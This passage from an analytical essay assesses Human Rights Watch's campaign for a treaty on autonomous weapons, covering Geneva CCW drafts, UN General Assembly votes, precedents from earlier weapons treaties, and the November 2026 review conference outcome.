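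Human Rights Watch told the secretary-general that such commitments were "completely insufficient and provide no restraint". Docherty and Wareham feared that the commitments could even encourage investment in autonomous weapons, by letting governments that oppose new law appear to be doing something. They believed a treaty would bind the countries that joined and put pressure on the rest by stigmatising the worst weapons. The organisation cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as its precedent, though it concedes that those are a much narrower class of weapon.

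Steene and Jenks called the declaration "only a first step" towards shared norms. They stressed that it covers far more than weapons, including software that advises commanders. Human Rights Watch's treaty would leave out such software because a person still decides whether to fire. The declaration also gained support quickly. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states that November. The United States, which develops these weapons and opposes a treaty, wrote and supported the declaration.

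An army that tested its weapons and defined their uses as the declaration asks would be restraining itself, so "no restraint" is too harsh. Human Rights Watch is more convincing about what happens when restraint becomes a disadvantage, because a government can drop a voluntary promise without breaking the law. But its own alternative, a treaty, depends heavily on stigma, because several of the main developers would probably refuse to join.

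### What happened to the demands

The secretary-general's report of August 2024 drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. Human Rights Watch (2024) cited a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 47 of the 58 supported "some form of prohibitions or regulations". This is a much weaker position than support for Human Rights Watch's two bans, because the phrase also covers governments that want only light regulation.

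The organisation then strengthened the human rights side of its case with *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which it published with the Harvard clinic in April 2025 and handed out at a UN General Assembly meeting that May (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The report examines six rights and principles, three of which, peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy, are new since its 2014 report on the subject. Human Rights Watch argues that AI-based weapons threaten privacy because their developers would need mass surveillance to train and test them. This argument applies equally to the targeting software that the treaty would not cover, and hardly at all to a simple heat-seeking weapon. Human Rights Watch also accepts the objection that people commit atrocities too, but argues that people can respect others' rights and face the consequences when they fail, while machines can do neither.

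By the summer of 2026, the expert group in Geneva had drafted a text that combined prohibitions and regulations, the structure Human Rights Watch wanted. On 1 September Docherty praised its paragraph 36, on human judgment and control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the paragraph called for a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and it allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission. These requirements were close to the operational component of 2023 but more detailed.

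The draft had no ban on targeting people. Docherty asked for one, and for references to human rights law, but said that these changes "can wait for negotiations". The ICRC likewise called the ban indispensable to any future treaty but said the draft was a sufficient basis for starting talks. Both organisations evidently judged that they could lose the rest of the text if they insisted on the ban.

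They still lost part of it two days later, when the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, had covered manufacturing, among other matters. The chair explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing duties. Switzerland's delegate called the revised draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

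The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also referred only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others.

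These cuts removed most of what Human Rights Watch had tried to add to existing law. The text no longer includes ethics, which the dignity argument depended on, or human rights law, so little of it applies to policing. It also omits predictability and reliability, which had made up the technological component of human control. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply, but a government that thinks existing law is enough could accept most of that. Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

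The ban on targeting people still had a prominent supporter in Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Shortly before the CCW's review conference that November, he called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", along with those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported his appeal on the day the conference opened, when the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on any binding treaty.

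## Negotiating by consensus in Geneva or by vote elsewhere

Any CCW member can block a decision, so the United States could expect to stop negotiations in November 2026. Four years earlier, in *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch had advised governments that wanted a treaty to avoid this problem by negotiating outside the CCW, either in a process of their own or through the UN General Assembly. They could decide by vote in both.

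Human Rights Watch argued that consensus favours powerful states in practice, even though every country has the same power to object, because a small state that blocks a proposal may anger allies it depends on, while a major power can object without much worry. The organisation also faulted the Geneva talks for having no shared purpose, since some members wanted no new law at all, and no deadline, which let states delay without consequence. It proposed instead that governments all committed to a treaty negotiate one by a set date, with a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions and participation by civil society.

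### Treaties "in 15 months or less"

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch told the UN secretary-general that negotiations outside the consensus-based talks in Geneva "can produce strong treaties in 15 months or less". It based this claim on the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

The landmine treaty began with a meeting of 75 states in Ottawa in October 1996, after negotiations in the CCW had produced only a weaker protocol on mines. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the other states to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. States adopted the text on 18 September 1997 and began signing it on 3 December, fourteen months after the Ottawa meeting.

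Norway started the cluster munitions process in late 2006, when a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations. At a conference in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states set themselves a deadline of the end of 2008 for a treaty. In Dublin on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the convention, about fifteen months after the Oslo conference and eighteen after Norway's announcement. The nuclear ban took less time. The General Assembly voted in late 2016 to convene negotiations, and governments adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017.

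So the claim holds, to within a few days, if each process is timed from the conference or resolution that launched it. That count is generous because it leaves out the preparatory work. Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and the Assembly then set up a working group before it agreed to negotiate, so the whole effort took more than four years. The six conferences on autonomous weapons look more like that preparatory stage. They took fourteen months, as long as the landmine process needed from challenge to signature, and by the end no host had issued a challenge like Axworthy's.

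Voting may also have mattered less than Human Rights Watch suggests. The landmine negotiators had a two-thirds rule but never used it, and the cluster munitions negotiators adopted their convention by acclamation. Human Rights Watch says the prospect of a vote kept governments flexible, which is plausible. But in both processes, governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a treaty before they could take full part in the final negotiations. Those that refused could only observe, so most of the likely blockers had already excluded themselves and nobody had to outvote them.

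Only the nuclear negotiations, which were open to every UN member, ended in a vote. One state voted against the treaty and one abstained. Under Geneva's consensus rule, that single objection would have blocked it. But the General Assembly route had a drawback for campaigners, because governments settled the final wording in meetings closed to civil society and the Red Cross.

### A treaty without the major military powers

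China, Russia and the United States have not joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way might bind Costa Rica, which has no army, but not Russia. Governments that prefer the CCW make a version of this argument when they point out that all the major military powers take part there.

Human Rights Watch replied that an outside process can include countries that have weapons to give up. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, as did two-thirds of those that had produced or used them. Human Rights Watch also argued that stigma also influences countries outside a treaty. As evidence, it said that as of 2022 many of the 47 countries that held cluster munitions but had not joined the convention were phasing them out.

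The stigma has not held everywhere. The United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention and gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty too. Stigma may be harder to create for autonomous weapons because they may be harder to identify. An unexploded submunition can be recognized as part of a cluster munition, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval, and the wreckage may not show whether it did.

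A treaty could still put some practical pressure on countries outside it. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties forbid members to carry out the banned activities or to assist with them. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons might prevent members from helping an allied military power outside the treaty use the prohibited weapons. The effect would depend on which allies joined, and small states with few military ties to the countries developing these weapons would add little.

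Human Rights Watch also tried to reassure governments that doubted the standing of a treaty made outside the UN. It compared memberships in 2022, when 164 states belonged to the landmine treaty, 126 to the CCW and 110 to the cluster munitions convention. The landmine treaty's membership is good evidence against that doubt, but the cluster munitions convention's is weaker evidence because it is smaller than the CCW's.

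Other governments had said in private that starting a second process would look like bad faith while Geneva was still considering proposals. Human Rights Watch pointed out that they could take part in both processes. The guiding principles of 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which does not exclude others. But the governments remained reluctant, as the votes in the General Assembly show.

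### What the General Assembly voted for

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee votes on a draft resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. Governments have voted on autonomous weapons there every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the secretary-general on governments' views |
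| Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 (Resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Same text |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | A meeting in New York open to all states |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Same text |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish its text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

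Compared like with like, the committee totals show no growth in yes votes: 164, 161, 156 and 163. Campaigners like to compare the full Assembly's 152 votes in December 2023 with its 166 a year later, but this is misleading because attendance changes from one vote to the next. In 2023 the total fell by twelve between the committee and the Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* makes the same comparison, but it also shows that five states, including Grenada and Botswana, recorded yes votes in the Assembly in 2024 after the committee had counted 161.

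*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) links to the UN's recording of the vote for the October 2026 figure, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number. Roughly as many governments were willing to call for negotiations in 2026 as had been willing to ask for a report in 2023, which is a real gain for supporters of a treaty. The gain is smaller than it sounds because the negotiations would be on "an instrument", which need not be binding.

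The opposition also changed. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents in November 2023, with China and Israel among those abstaining. The United States was in neither group, but in October 2026, according to Løvold, it voted no, together with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States, the most important country to change its position in these votes, moved away from a treaty.

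The 2024 resolution led to the first General Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York on 12–13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's press release *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries that did not belong to the CCW. Many called for a treaty. Human Rights Watch valued the Assembly because it let governments discuss ethics, human rights and the spread of the weapons, topics the CCW had mostly neglected. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records that Egypt's delegate had argued on ethical grounds, after the first committee vote, that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill.

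None of this was negotiation, however. Human Rights Watch counted 123 states that voted in 2016 to convene talks on a nuclear ban, and by May 2025 it counted more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons. There was arguably enough support for an Assembly process, but the majority voted to ask a body that works by consensus to negotiate.

Many of these governments evidently preferred a smaller chance of a treaty that included the major powers to a better chance of one without them. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". A year later more than 70 states backed the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the research project of Stop Killer Robots.

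### Whether the conferences changed any votes

There is little clear evidence that the regional conferences persuaded the governments that took part. No Latin American or Caribbean government opposed the resolution or abstained in November 2023, nine months after the San José conference, but the Assembly had never voted on the subject before, so there is no earlier vote to compare. Some of the region's governments had also taken a position before the conference. Brazil had joined the protest against the abuse of consensus in December 2021, and in July 2022 Panama objected when Russia, India and the United States praised autonomous weapons in the expert group.

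The only apparent change of sides was in West Africa. Mali and Niger voted no in November 2023, but neither was among the three opponents in December 2024 or the five in October 2026. The Freetown conference, held between the first two votes, is an unlikely cause because both countries had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. They may not have become supporters either, since they could have abstained or not voted. No other West African, Latin American or Caribbean state voted no in any of the three votes.

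The order of events also rules out some claims of influence. Austria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone held their conferences after the committee had approved the first resolution by its largest margin in favour. The Manila meeting took place eight days before the full Assembly confirmed the resolution with fewer yes votes than it had received in committee. In 2023, the ICRC presented the San José communiqué and the Luxembourg conference as signs of existing momentum.

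Austria's influence is easier to trace, though it came as much from work in New York as from its conference. Austria tabled the 2023 resolution with 43 co-sponsors, as the ICRC noted, a year after reading out the joint statement of 70 states. It had been calling for "urgent negotiations on prohibitions" since at least December 2021, so the Vienna conference continued a campaign that was already well under way.

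At the New York meeting, Costa Rica raised the accountability gap. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, argued that every UN member should help write the rules, whatever its size or technology: "The risks are global and so must be the response." Many Caribbean governments had met outside Geneva for the same reason. The regional conferences may well have helped bring countries outside the CCW to New York, which would be a useful achievement, though more modest than changing votes.

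Latin American diplomats were also prominent in Geneva in 2026. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among seven countries that proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru drafted the mandate that the review conference would consider. This fits the promise in the Belén Communiqué to work together for a treaty, but it is impossible to tell from the votes whether these governments would have done less without the communiqué.

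### Human Rights Watch returns to the CCW

In its May 2024 submission, Human Rights Watch said that the CCW had "run its course" and that negotiating a treaty there was "impossible". On 1 September 2026, without mentioning that assessment, Docherty asked the CCW to adopt, at its review conference, a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch argued that anything less than adopting the draft would undo twelve years of discussion and three years of drafting.

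After the expert group adopted its shortened text, Human Rights Watch called the coming conference "a decisive moment". On 12 November, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that civilians would be "dangerously exposed" if governments failed to act. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026) attributed the appeal to a coalition of human rights groups.

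The change was more gradual than the two statements suggest. In 2022 Human Rights Watch had already argued that the goal mattered more than the forum, and it never told governments to stop working in Geneva. By 2026 the CCW also had a text that all its members had accepted, which it had lacked in 2024, though the text did not say whether it would become law. Many treaty supporters had settled on the CCW too. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the two organisations thought the review conference "offers the clearest path available". Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that the forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

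Backing the CCW was a reasonable choice in September 2026. No government had opened negotiations anywhere else, so a campaigner who still called Geneva hopeless would have had little to offer. But the consensus rule that had led Human Rights Watch to call negotiations impossible was still in force, and Russia and the United States still did not want a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

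The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

Treaty supporters had disagreed beforehand mainly about speed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Schialer's compromise gave governments fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year limit and, according to Løvold, urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol. The difference between a protocol and "an instrument" mattered more than the timetable, because a CCW protocol is a treaty that binds every state accepting it.

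The United States and Russia opposed negotiations on a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Not all of these states had necessarily committed to supporting a treaty, but their number is equivalent to about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 members.

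The delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting was done. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to Russia's opposition. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, singled out the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Because the talks required consensus, either country could have blocked such a mandate alone.

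Switzerland's Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the compromise, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward". The Red Cross said it "regrets" that the members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator, and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

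The Swiss assessment has some merit. Under the 2023 mandate, the expert group had only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Now it has to write the instrument itself by a set date. But the 2023 mandate left the instrument's legal status open, and governments have now left it open for another two years. The group can recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but Russia or the United States could help draft the entire text and still refuse to make any of it legally binding.
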